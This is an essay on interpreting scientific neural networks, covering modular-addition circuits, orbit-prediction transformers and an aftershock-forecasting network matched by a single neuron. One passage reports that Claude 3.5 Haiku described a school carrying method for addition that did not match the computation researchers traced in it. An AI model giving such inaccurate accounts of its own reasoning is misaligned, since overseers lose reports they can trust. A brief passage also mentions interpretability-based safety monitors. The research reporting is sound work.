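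The gas network may have no method that anyone could state briefly, but a histogram is a poor way to find out. The weights of a network that adds numbers can also look random until someone examines them in suitable coordinates.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like a clock, on which three hours after 10 is 1. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 20 = 7. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a small network that had learned this task. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network by finding the causal mechanisms inside it.

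The network was a *transformer*, which reads a sequence of symbols and uses an operation called attention to pass information between positions. It had one layer, with 512 units after the attention step, and it read two numbers followed by an equals sign. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

The network represents each number as a list of 128 values, called its embedding, which is learned during training. The researchers tracked how these values changed as the number rose from 0 to 112, and used a Fourier transform to split them into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were significantly present, and the later parts of the network mainly used five. Those five waves complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles over the 113 numbers.

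Let k be one of these five numbers of cycles, and let w = 2πk/113. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network adds a and b as follows:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). Each pair of values gives a point on a circle, so each number has become an angle.
2. The attention step and the 512 units add the two angles, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
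3. For every possible answer c, the last weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This takes only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c.
4. The network adds up the results for the five waves, and its answer is the c with the highest total.

The cosine in step 3 is 1 when c is the right answer and smaller for every other c. Adding 113 rotates the angle by a whole number of turns, so the network does not need to subtract 113 when a sum reaches 113 or more.

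A modulus of 7 is small enough to work through by hand. Take 5 + 4, which is 9, or 2 modulo 7. For the wave with one cycle, each step is 360/7 = 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees. Their cosines are −0.223 and −0.901, and their sines are −0.975 and −0.434. Step 2 gives

cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = −0.22

sin(w(a + b)) = (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.97

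These are the coordinates of 102.9 degrees, the angle that belongs to 2. Steps 3 and 4 then give the scores below, with a second wave of two cycles added:

| Possible answer c | One-cycle wave | Two-cycle wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
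| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads by 0.38 with one wave and by 1.60 with two. Extra waves matter much more for a modulus of 113, where the right answer would lead by only about 0.0015 with one. Each of the five waves is nearly as high at different wrong answers, but all of them peak at the right answer.

### Taking the waves out

A formula can match a network's outputs without describing how the network produces them. Nanda and colleagues therefore also ran *ablations*, in which researchers remove part of a model to see what changes. Removing any one of the five waves from the outputs sharply increased the loss, while removing any other wave did not increase it.

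They also intervened on the 512 units. The algorithm implies that the last weights should use only ten combinations of these units, a sine and a cosine for each wave. The table gives the loss after several such changes:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five waves in the outputs | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten combinations of units | 0.00000012 |
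| Remove the ten combinations | 5.27 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 units with formulas for a single wave | 0.00000025 |

Guessing evenly among the 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so without the ten combinations the network did worse than guessing. The improvements in the second and third rows are too small to matter in practice, but they show that the network needed nothing outside the five waves. The proposed algorithm also passes Woodward's test, because it correctly predicts which changes to the network matter. The bell curves of the gas network gave no such predictions.

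The algorithm also helped to explain the network's delayed improvement on test questions, which researchers call *grokking*. The network soon answered all its training questions correctly, but it did badly on the test questions until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five waves at each stage. For the first 1,400 passes it memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400 it built up the circular method, but its test loss barely moved, so the test score gave no sign of this large internal change. The score improved only when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers.

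### The clock and the pizza

Other networks may learn the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59, changing only the attention step. Networks with standard attention seemed to use the method above, which the researchers named the *clock*. A network with attention fixed at a constant still answered every question correctly, but its outputs did not fit the clock.

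Zhong and colleagues proposed that the network used a method they called the *pizza*. The numbers again lie on a circle, but the network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. In the modulo-7 example, the average for 5 + 4 is the point (−0.56, −0.70), and for 6 + 3 it is (−0.14, −0.17). Both sums equal 2, and both points lie on the same line through the centre. The point for 1 + 1, at (0.62, 0.78), is also on that line, but on the opposite side of the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the network must identify which line the average is closest to, like finding the slice of a pizza that a piece of pepperoni is on.

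The clock method has to multiply values from the two inputs, which standard attention makes possible. The pizza method only needs absolute values to treat opposite slices alike, and units that use the "max" function can compute these easily, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

For a single wave, the two methods give an answer c these scores:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

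The clock always gives the right answer a score of 1, while the pizza's score depends on the numbers being added. With the one-cycle wave modulo 7, the pizza gives the right answer 0.90 for 5 + 4 but 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other and their average is near the centre, where all the slices meet. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. When they kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the outputs and the clock formula for 75 per cent. That circle alone gave 33 per cent correct answers and three circles together gave 91 per cent, so the network uses other circles to make up for the sums that one circle handles poorly.

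They then gradually varied attention between constant and standard. The networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp threshold, which was higher in networks with wider layers. Varying the attention thus seemed to change the method without affecting the test score.

Some networks apparently used neither method. Of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect test accuracy, only 34 per cent passed their strict test for circular embeddings, as did only 6 per cent of the four-layer networks they trained. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left those networks' methods for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), however, describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

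### One method or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) think that the clock and the pizza are versions of one general strategy rather than different methods. They relate this strategy to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that any number from 0 to 90 can be identified by its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split this way. Instead, each wave narrows the answer down to numbers that are close together on its circle, and several waves together leave only one. The number of waves needed should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found this growth in networks of several designs.

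In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They grouped all the units that share a frequency and examined the values entering each group. In a network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of the clock, these values formed the same flat disc as in the pizza network, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of their variation. They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which inputs activated each unit most strongly. The results for standard and constant attention were almost indistinguishable.

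If they are right, step 2 of the account by Nanda and colleagues needs revising. The first-layer units would add a wave in a to a wave in b, and the "max" function would take the place of multiplication. The circular embeddings and the final comparison with each possible answer would remain. Replacing units with formulas did not settle this point, because it tested only the units' outputs, and different procedures can produce nearly the same outputs.

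Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same method. McCracken and colleagues compare the method to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that a network has no single correct division into parts, just as biologists can study an organism at the level of organs, cells or molecules. They think the best level depends on whether someone wants to control a model, predict how it will generalise or detect deception. This seems a fair reply to anyone who asks for the one true algorithm. But researchers can measure the shape of the values that enter a group of units, and choosing a level does not settle that part of the dispute.

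### From small networks to language models

The modulo-113 network was an unusually easy case because the researchers knew the right answer to every possible question and already knew the trigonometry needed to recognise the method. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and they note that larger models use more and bigger circuits for harder tasks.

The units in larger networks also seemed harder to interpret. Williams and colleagues describe evidence that one unit can respond to several unrelated properties of the input. A common explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units. If the hypothesis is right, researchers have to find these combinations, usually called features, before they can trace the network's method.

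Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced addition in this way in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They trained a second, more readable network to imitate the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and followed the features that contributed to its answer to 36 + 59. One path estimated the size of the sum. A parallel path determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, which is addition modulo 10, and the two results combined to give 95.

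When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the standard school method, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but it does not match the computation they had traced. One likely reason is that the model learned to describe addition from people's explanations and learned to do addition separately. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they were studying an imitation of the model.

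Some researchers have challenged the view that individual neurons are hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

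Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless scaled back its ambition to explain models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. The team finds tools that translate a network's internal activity into text more promising. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team does not think them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

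A network can have readable neurons and still not be fully explained. About 85 per cent of the neurons in the modulo-113 network closely follow a single wave, but researchers still disagree about how those neurons combine two numbers. A language model has far more neurons, and nobody can state in one line what it is supposed to compute. The same is true of scientific networks such as GraphCast, which forecasts the weather, even though researchers have found some readable features in it.

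## Planetary orbits predicted without the law of gravity

Unlike language or the weather, the motion of a planet around a star has an explanation that can be written in one line. Early in the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. This allowed astronomers to predict a planet's position, but it didn't explain why the orbit is an ellipse. Newton derived the ellipse from a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and used the same force to explain the tides.

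In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits had learned anything like Newton's law. The network predicted positions almost perfectly, but when the researchers trained it further to predict forces, its predictions didn't fit any sensible law of gravity.

### Ten million simulated solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The stars had 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass, and the planets orbited at average distances of 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's. The researchers recorded positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest.

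The network was a transformer, like the ones that learned modular addition, but with 109 million parameters. Because transformers usually read separate symbols, called tokens, the researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and gave every bin its own token. The network trained on 20 billion tokens, learning to predict each token from the ones before it.

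The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. This score slightly overstates the network's skill, because the errors that Vafa and colleagues report imply that guessing "the planet has not moved" would get about 0.998. But the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that guess's for predictions one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller for predictions 100 steps ahead.

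### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned by giving it small new tasks and looking at how it generalised from a few examples, rather than by searching its weights. Many different rules can fit a few examples, so how a network generalises from them depends on its inductive bias. They call this test an *inductive bias probe*.

It is easiest to follow on a simpler problem that the researchers also studied. A walker starts at the first of five positions on a line, and a network reads the walker's moves ("left", "right" or "stay"). For a new task, the researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and *fine-tuned* the network, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples, here 100 labelled sequences. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so a network that tracks the walker's position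 should give them the same label, whatever that label is.

Repeating this with 100 different labellings produced two scores. The first measures how consistently the network treats sequences that end at the same position as equivalent, and the second measures how well it distinguishes sequences that end at different positions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, while an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

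Yet the transformer's predicted next move had always been legal. Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same three moves, and the networks were more likely to confuse positions that had the same legal moves. Similarly, when the researchers fine-tuned a network trained on the board game Othello to report the whole board, it often reported a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. The networks seem to have kept track of little beyond what their training task required.

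The counterpart of the walker's position is the planet's *state*, which consists of the masses of the planet and the star and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star. Under Newton's laws, the state determines how the planet will move. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small data sets, each with a different quantity computed from the state, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the orbit network on each one. They compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that was given the true state. The oracle made similar predictions for similar states. The orbit network often made different predictions for nearly identical states and similar predictions for very different ones.

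### A different formula for every sample

The researchers also asked for a quantity that Newton's theory defines directly, the force between a planet and its star:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers first fine-tuned the network on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used *symbolic regression* to look for a law in its answers.

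Symbolic regression is an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Suppose the forces at distances 1, 2 and 4 are 16, 4 and 1. A program builds candidate formulas from a list of permitted operations and compares their errors:

| Formula | Predicted forces | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 15 |
| 16/r | 16, 8, 4 | 7 |
| 16/r² | 16, 4, 1 | 0 |

Each formula is more complicated than the one above it but fits better. The program chooses the third because a longer formula could not improve on it. There are too many formulas to try them all, since ten symbols can form ten billion strings of length ten. The program instead keeps modifying the most promising candidates.

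Vafa and colleagues ran the search on five random samples of the network's predictions, which they called galaxies:

| Sample | Best formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas do not include distance. The second formula can vary only between 0.54 and 1, while the true force on a planet is about 20,000 times stronger at 0.3 astronomical units than at 42. The same search found Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so it could find the law when the predictions reflected it.

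Symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find even when none fits well, so the formulas in the table are not evidence that the network learned those laws. If the predictions had followed any single simple law, right or wrong, the five samples should have given the same formula.

The task was arguably unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so it can hardly be inferred from a record of positions. The researchers partly dealt with this problem by including two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. After that, only the distance varied within a system. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal their masses. The formula from that network was m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong.

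The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* also objects that 109 million parameters is very small for a "foundation model", a large model that people adapt to many tasks, and that a larger network might succeed. Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten of the force values, without saying that the values were forces, and most of the predictions for the remaining values were poor. But this was a small experiment, and much stronger models have since replaced all three. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said that the study tested only whether models had made the leap so far, not whether they could.

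### Seven thousand unrelated tokens

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to specific design choices in the model, including the division of space into bins. Each bin is a token whose embedding is random at the start of training, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501 and far from bin 12.

Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and looked for the bins' true order in its embeddings. The best match they found had an R² of about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit as the network represented it, they saw four fuzzy clouds instead of a ring. They argue that a network with such a poor map of space cannot compute the force, because the force depends on distance. They acknowledge that the network might store a better map in a more complicated form. It probably does recover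 positions in its later layers, since its predictions are so accurate.

In small experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the map improved with more data and got worse with more bins. According to the formula they fitted, ten times as many bins need about 14 times as much data. With 7,000 bins, longer embeddings did not help and extra data helped less and less. Reducing the number of bins to 128 improved the map greatly. This is some evidence that the original network's size was not its main problem, although they did not test very large networks.

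The network can also take the coordinates as ordinary numbers, without bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, with worse results. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to *error accumulation*. To predict far ahead, a network has to use its own predictions as inputs, so a small error in one step makes the next step worse. Their first networks often predicted that the planet would fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. Bins limit this problem by restricting each prediction to a fixed set of values. Adding random noise to the input positions during training worked better, because it made the network less sensitive to slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers were more accurate than those that used bins, whatever the amount of training data.

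### Two positions or a hundred

Even these more accurate networks did not work out the force precisely. They could still look back over 100 earlier positions, while Newton's laws need only the last two. If a planet felt no force, it would cover the same distance in the same direction in each time step. Any departure from that straight line comes from the acceleration, so for a short time step Δt

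next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

For example, on a circular orbit of radius 1, with a time step of 0.2 and units in which the acceleration towards the star is 1/r², a planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one step. Continuing in a straight line for another step would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Adding the acceleration, (−1, 0), multiplied by the square of the time step, 0.04, changes the prediction to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

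Liu and colleagues therefore varied the *context*, the number of positions that the network could see. They then checked whether two kinds of quantity could be read from its internal values. Some described the force, and others described the whole ellipse, such as its length and width. The table gives the approximate R² for each:

| Context | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
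| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given two positions, the network seems to calculate a force and take one step, as Newton would. Given 100, it seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, as Kepler would. Context lengths in between gave intermediate results. A change in the architecture appeared to change the method, as with the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition.

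The network with the longer context made better long-range predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise having less effect on an ellipse fitted to many positions than on a prediction from two. But if a passing object knocked the planet onto a new orbit, the network that uses two positions should adjust after a couple of steps, while the other would keep fitting an ellipse to positions from both before and after the collision. Liu and colleagues expect a Newtonian model to predict better in unfamiliar situations like this, but they did not test it.

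Their problem was also easier than the original one because they gave every star the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In the simulations by Vafa and colleagues, one star could be ten times as massive as another, and a planet curves more sharply around a heavier star. A network would need at least three of the planet's positions to tell how heavy the star is.

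Liu and colleagues also did not run the inductive bias probe on their own networks. They showed that a network can contain accurate information about the force, but they did not test whether it would use this information when learning a new task, as Vafa and colleagues had done.

### What a linear probe shows

The R² values in the table come from *linear probes*. To build one, a researcher records the values of a network's internal units for many inputs and looks for a weighted sum of those values that matches some quantity of interest. If the sum also matches closely on new inputs, the network's internal values contain the quantity in a simple form. Liu and colleagues probed many points in the network and reported the best result for each quantity.

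A successful probe does not show that the network uses the quantity the probe recovers. The counting network for the staircase lamp has two middle units, a and b, and its output is a − 2b. The sum a + 2b is 0 when no switch is up, 1 when one is up and 4 when both are, which is the square of the number of switches that are up. A probe for that square would therefore have a perfect R², but the network never calculates the square, and the lamp does not depend on it.

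The orbit networks raise a similar doubt. Rearranging the formula for the next position gives

acceleration × Δt² ≈ next position − 2 × current position + previous position

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of three positions. A probe could therefore find the horizontal and vertical parts of the force in any network that predicts accurately and keeps the last two positions among its internal values, whatever method the network uses. But the probe also found the overall strength of the force, which is not a weighted sum of positions, so that result is better evidence that the network calculates something like Newton's force.

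Ablation, the method used in the study of the modulo-113 network, would be a stronger test. Liu and colleagues did not report removing the force from their network to see whether its predictions got worse. They acknowledge that a researcher has to know in advance what to probe for.

### Newton's law from the real solar system

Symbolic regression has recovered Newton's law of gravity from a neural network, but the network had a good deal of physics built in. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained it on 30 years of positions, at half-hour intervals, for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The positions came from NASA's Horizons system, which calculates them from equations of motion fitted to observations, so they were not raw telescope records.

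Their network considers every pair of bodies. For each pair, a small neural network takes the distance and direction from one body to the other, along with a number for each body, and returns a push or pull. The rest of the design follows Newton:

- The pull of body A on body B is equal and opposite to the pull of B on A, which is Newton's third law.
- Each body's acceleration is the sum of the pulls on it divided by its own number, which is Newton's second law and makes the number a mass.
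- Only relative positions matter, so moving the whole solar system changes nothing. The researchers also rotated the data at random during training, to teach the network that no direction is special.

During training, the model had to learn the masses and how the force depends on mass and distance. The researchers fixed the Sun's mass at 1 because doubling every mass and every force would have left the accelerations the same.

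Lemos and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on 500 outputs of the small network, and the best formula was Newton's law of gravitation. When they refitted the masses using this formula, the values were almost exactly right. They used a network first because searching directly for a formula would have taken far longer, whereas gradient descent can fit a network to the data efficiently.

The formula predicted the orbits much more accurately than the network it came from. Lemos and colleagues attribute this to the search's strong bias toward simple formulas, which removed the network's small errors. They add that the formula should work for whole galaxies, while the network is reliable only on inputs like its training data.

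Vafa and colleagues cite this success and describe building in such knowledge as a promising way to improve their own kind of model. But that knowledge makes the rediscovery a less impressive example of how to find unknown laws, because Lemos and colleagues already knew which part of the network would represent a force. They say that no method can discover a theory without some assumptions.

Other researchers have built in fewer assumptions. *Machine learning and serving of discrete field theories* (2019) assumed only a general form of equation linking three successive positions, and learned the rest from six simulated orbits. The resulting model correctly predicted the orbits of objects launched at higher speeds without being given Newton's laws or learning them. Some video models have far fewer assumptions built in, because they learn only to predict pixels. *Physical Laws without Physics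 Loss?* (2026) reports that such models learn to reproduce physical laws "to varying degrees".

### Whether accuracy costs understanding

In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2020) argues that in some fields scientists have to choose between accurate models and models that help them understand. One example is the part of the brain that controls movement. In a simple model from 1986, each neuron has a preferred direction, and the arm moves in the average of these directions, weighted by how strongly the neurons fire. If the neurons that prefer "down" fire strongly and those that prefer "left" fire moderately, it is easy to see that the arm will move down and slightly to the left. Neural networks now predict movements more accurately, but nobody can roughly predict their output without running them.

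Chirimuuta doubts that better tools for interpreting networks will remove the trade-off. Even if researchers could write down the formula such a network had learned, it would be non-linear and have too many terms for anyone to grasp. On this view, a simple model can provide understanding even though it is false, because reality is too complicated to understand without simplification.

Chirimuuta expects a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy only where simple functions describe a system badly, and accepts that some models are both simple and accurate. The formula from Lemos and colleagues was both simpler and more accurate than the network, which fits this view because a simple function describes gravity between two bodies well. Simple functions may describe the weather badly, and some weather models have become less accurate as researchers made them more physical.

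Of Liu and colleagues' two networks, the one that calculated forces was worse at long-range prediction because it had learned the force only approximately and its errors accumulated. This doesn't show that accuracy must be traded for understanding, since Newton's law generated the data and would have been more accurate than either network. The other network's ellipse is at least as easy to picture as a force, but it can't be used to answer questions such as what would happen if the star were twice as heavy.

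Crook and Kästner reply to Chirimuuta in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*. They accept that accurate models may be harder to understand, but deny that such models must therefore provide less understanding of the world. In their example, five factors determine some behaviour. Bob predicts it by adding up two quantities, and he understands his model perfectly. Alice's model covers all five factors, but she ignores one and sometimes mixes up the others' weights. Her predictions are still better than Bob's, and Crook and Kästner conclude that she understands the behaviour better.

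They are right that understanding a model is different from understanding what it models. But the example assumes that Alice's five quantities correspond to the real factors, and users of a deep network usually don't know whether this is true of their network. Vafa and colleagues' network predicted orbits extremely well, but someone with only that network could not have used it to say how gravity changes with distance. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* draws a similar lesson for brain research. It argues that a theory is useful beyond its original data because it is compressed enough for people to apply to new problems, as Newton's law carried over from planets to falling apples.

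Crook and Kästner expect understanding to require more than studying the network. They suggest that neuroscientists train a network on a task animals perform, work out how the network does it, and then test whether the brain does it the same way. As evidence that the second step is possible, they describe an image network in which more than 50,000 parameters detect curves by a method researchers could explain in a few sentences.

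In the orbit studies, that step depended heavily on prior knowledge. Liu and colleagues recognised the force and the ellipse because they knew what to look for. Lemos and colleagues did not have to specify the formula in advance, but they designed their network so that one part could only represent a force. Neuroscientists studying a poorly understood part of the brain often have neither advantage, so they rely more on the final step, experiments on the brain itself.

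## Earthquake aftershocks and a deep network matched by two parameters

Seismologists are better at forecasting how many aftershocks will follow a large earthquake than where they will occur. In 1894 Fusakichi Omori described how aftershocks become rarer with time, and later researchers found similar laws for their number and size. In 2018 a team from Harvard and Google reported that a deep network predicted aftershock locations far better than the standard physical criterion. Seven months later, two researchers in Zurich matched the network's score with a single neuron.

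### Stress changes without their signs

When a fault slips in a large earthquake, or *mainshock*, it changes the stress in the rock around it. The standard criterion, the Coulomb failure stress change, measures how much closer this brings another fault to slipping:

ΔCFS = Δτ + μΔσ

Here Δτ is the increase in shear stress along the second fault, Δσ is the decrease in the pressure that clamps its two sides together, and μ is a friction coefficient, often 0.4. If the shear stress and the clamping pressure both rise by 0.05 megapascals (MPa), the result is 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.03 MPa, so the fault is closer to slipping. Where the result is negative, the theory predicts a "stress shadow" with few aftershocks.

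For *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (2018), DeVries, Viégas and colleagues collected 199 models of how faults had slipped in 118 mainshocks. They divided the surrounding rock into 5-kilometre cubes and calculated the stress change at the centre of each. They then trained a network on about three-quarters of the mainshocks to predict whether a cube would contain at least one aftershock within a year, and tested it on the rest. The network had six hidden layers of 50 units, with 13,451 weights and constants in all.

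Six numbers describe the stress change at a point, three for squeezing or stretching and three for shearing. The network received only their absolute values, plus the negatives of those values, which added no information. It could not tell squeezing from stretching, so it could not have calculated the Coulomb stress even if that were the right answer. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, objects that the team gave no physical reason for this choice of inputs.

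### The area under the curve

DeVries and colleagues scored the forecasts by the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC. Suppose a forecast gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two cubes that had aftershocks, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 to three that did not. A threshold of 0.5 flags one of the two aftershock cubes and one of the other three. The ROC curve plots these two rates, here 50 and 33 per cent, for every possible threshold. If each aftershock cube is paired with each of the other cubes, the area under the curve equals the share of pairs in which the aftershock cube has the higher score. Here that is five of the six pairs, or 0.83. Random guessing gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

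The network scored 0.849 and the Coulomb criterion 0.583. Neither was precise about individual cubes, since only 1.8 per cent of the cubes in the training data contained an aftershock. Aftershocks occurred in 6 per cent of the test cubes that the network flagged at a threshold of 0.5, and in 3 per cent of those that the Coulomb criterion flagged at a threshold of 0.01 MPa.

### Forty candidates for the network's map

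DeVries and colleagues studied the network's method by running it on an imaginary earthquake of about magnitude 7, rather than by searching its weights. In this earthquake, a straight fault 60 kilometres long slipped by 1 metre along its whole length. The resulting map showed a high risk of aftershocks within about 10 kilometres of the fault in every direction, including places where the Coulomb criterion predicts a stress shadow.

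They then compared this map with maps of 40 known quantities, after rescaling each one and passing it through an S-shaped function to give values between 0 and 1. Symbolic regression would have built new formulas, but this was a search through a fixed list. Three quantities each accounted for more than 98 per cent of the variation in the network's map:

- the maximum change in shear stress
- the von Mises criterion, which combines the parts of the stress change that distort rock without changing its volume
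- the sum of the absolute values of the six stress components.

None of the three depends on whether the rock was squeezed or stretched, which is unsurprising given the inputs. The last is the sum of six of the inputs, so a single unit could compute it.

The team also used the first two measures directly as forecasts, with no network. In one test they included rock down to 50 kilometres, and in another they stopped 5 kilometres below the deepest slip:

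| Forecast | AUC, down to 50 km | AUC, shallower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Coulomb stress change | 0.583 | 0.580 |
| Maximum shear stress change | 0.847 | 0.838 |
| Von Mises criterion | 0.847 | 0.838 |
| Network | 0.849 | 0.833 |

The network scored 0.002 higher in one test and 0.005 lower in the other. DeVries and colleagues also trained 20 networks on smaller data sets with only one slip model per mainshock, and 18 of them scored higher than both stress measures. The network may therefore have had a small real advantage, but a single stress measure achieved nearly all of the same improvement over the Coulomb criterion.

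### One neuron

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, replaced the network with a logistic regression, which is equivalent to one unit with an S-shaped output:

probability = 1/(1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ x))

Here x is one of the simple stress measures, and β₀ and β₁ are the only fitted parameters. This model had an AUC of 0.85 and a precision of 5.4 per cent, the same as the deep network had when they reran it. *Nature*, which had published the original study, printed their comment that October as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*.

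The AUC depends only on the order in which a forecast ranks the cubes. The formula gives a higher probability whenever x is higher, so changing β₀, or changing β₁ to any other positive number, doesn't change the ranking. The stress measure alone therefore determines the AUC, and the two fitted parameters are needed only to turn that measure into a probability.

Mignan and Broccardo also tried a model with no stress in it. Its inputs were the distance r from a cube to the part of the fault that slipped and the average slip d, both in metres, and the expression in the exponent became

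10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d

The AUC rose slightly, to 0.86. For a slip of 1 metre, the model gives an aftershock probability of 0.71 at 10 kilometres and 0.19 at 100 kilometres. These probabilities are too high because the model learned from data in which half the cubes had aftershocks. Correcting for the true share of such cubes in the training data reduces the 0.71 to about 0.04. The coefficients imply that the odds of an aftershock are almost exactly proportional to the square root of the slip and inversely proportional to the distance, so four times as much slip produces the same odds twice as far away.

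Mignan thinks the network was too elaborate for its task. It processed each cube separately, so it had no whole map in which to find complicated shapes. Its data amounted to a table with 12 input columns, whereas even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. Brendan Meade, one of the network's designers, replied that the close match with a simpler model was "a core result of our paper", according to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019). He has a fair point about the stress measures, although deep learning got the credit in the paper's title and the publicity.

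Aftershock patterns had a short description that was adequate for the question DeVries and colleagues asked, though someone who knew only their network might have concluded that the patterns were too complicated for one. The opacity came from their choice of model, so it is weak evidence about how complicated the earthquakes are.

### The dispute over data leakage

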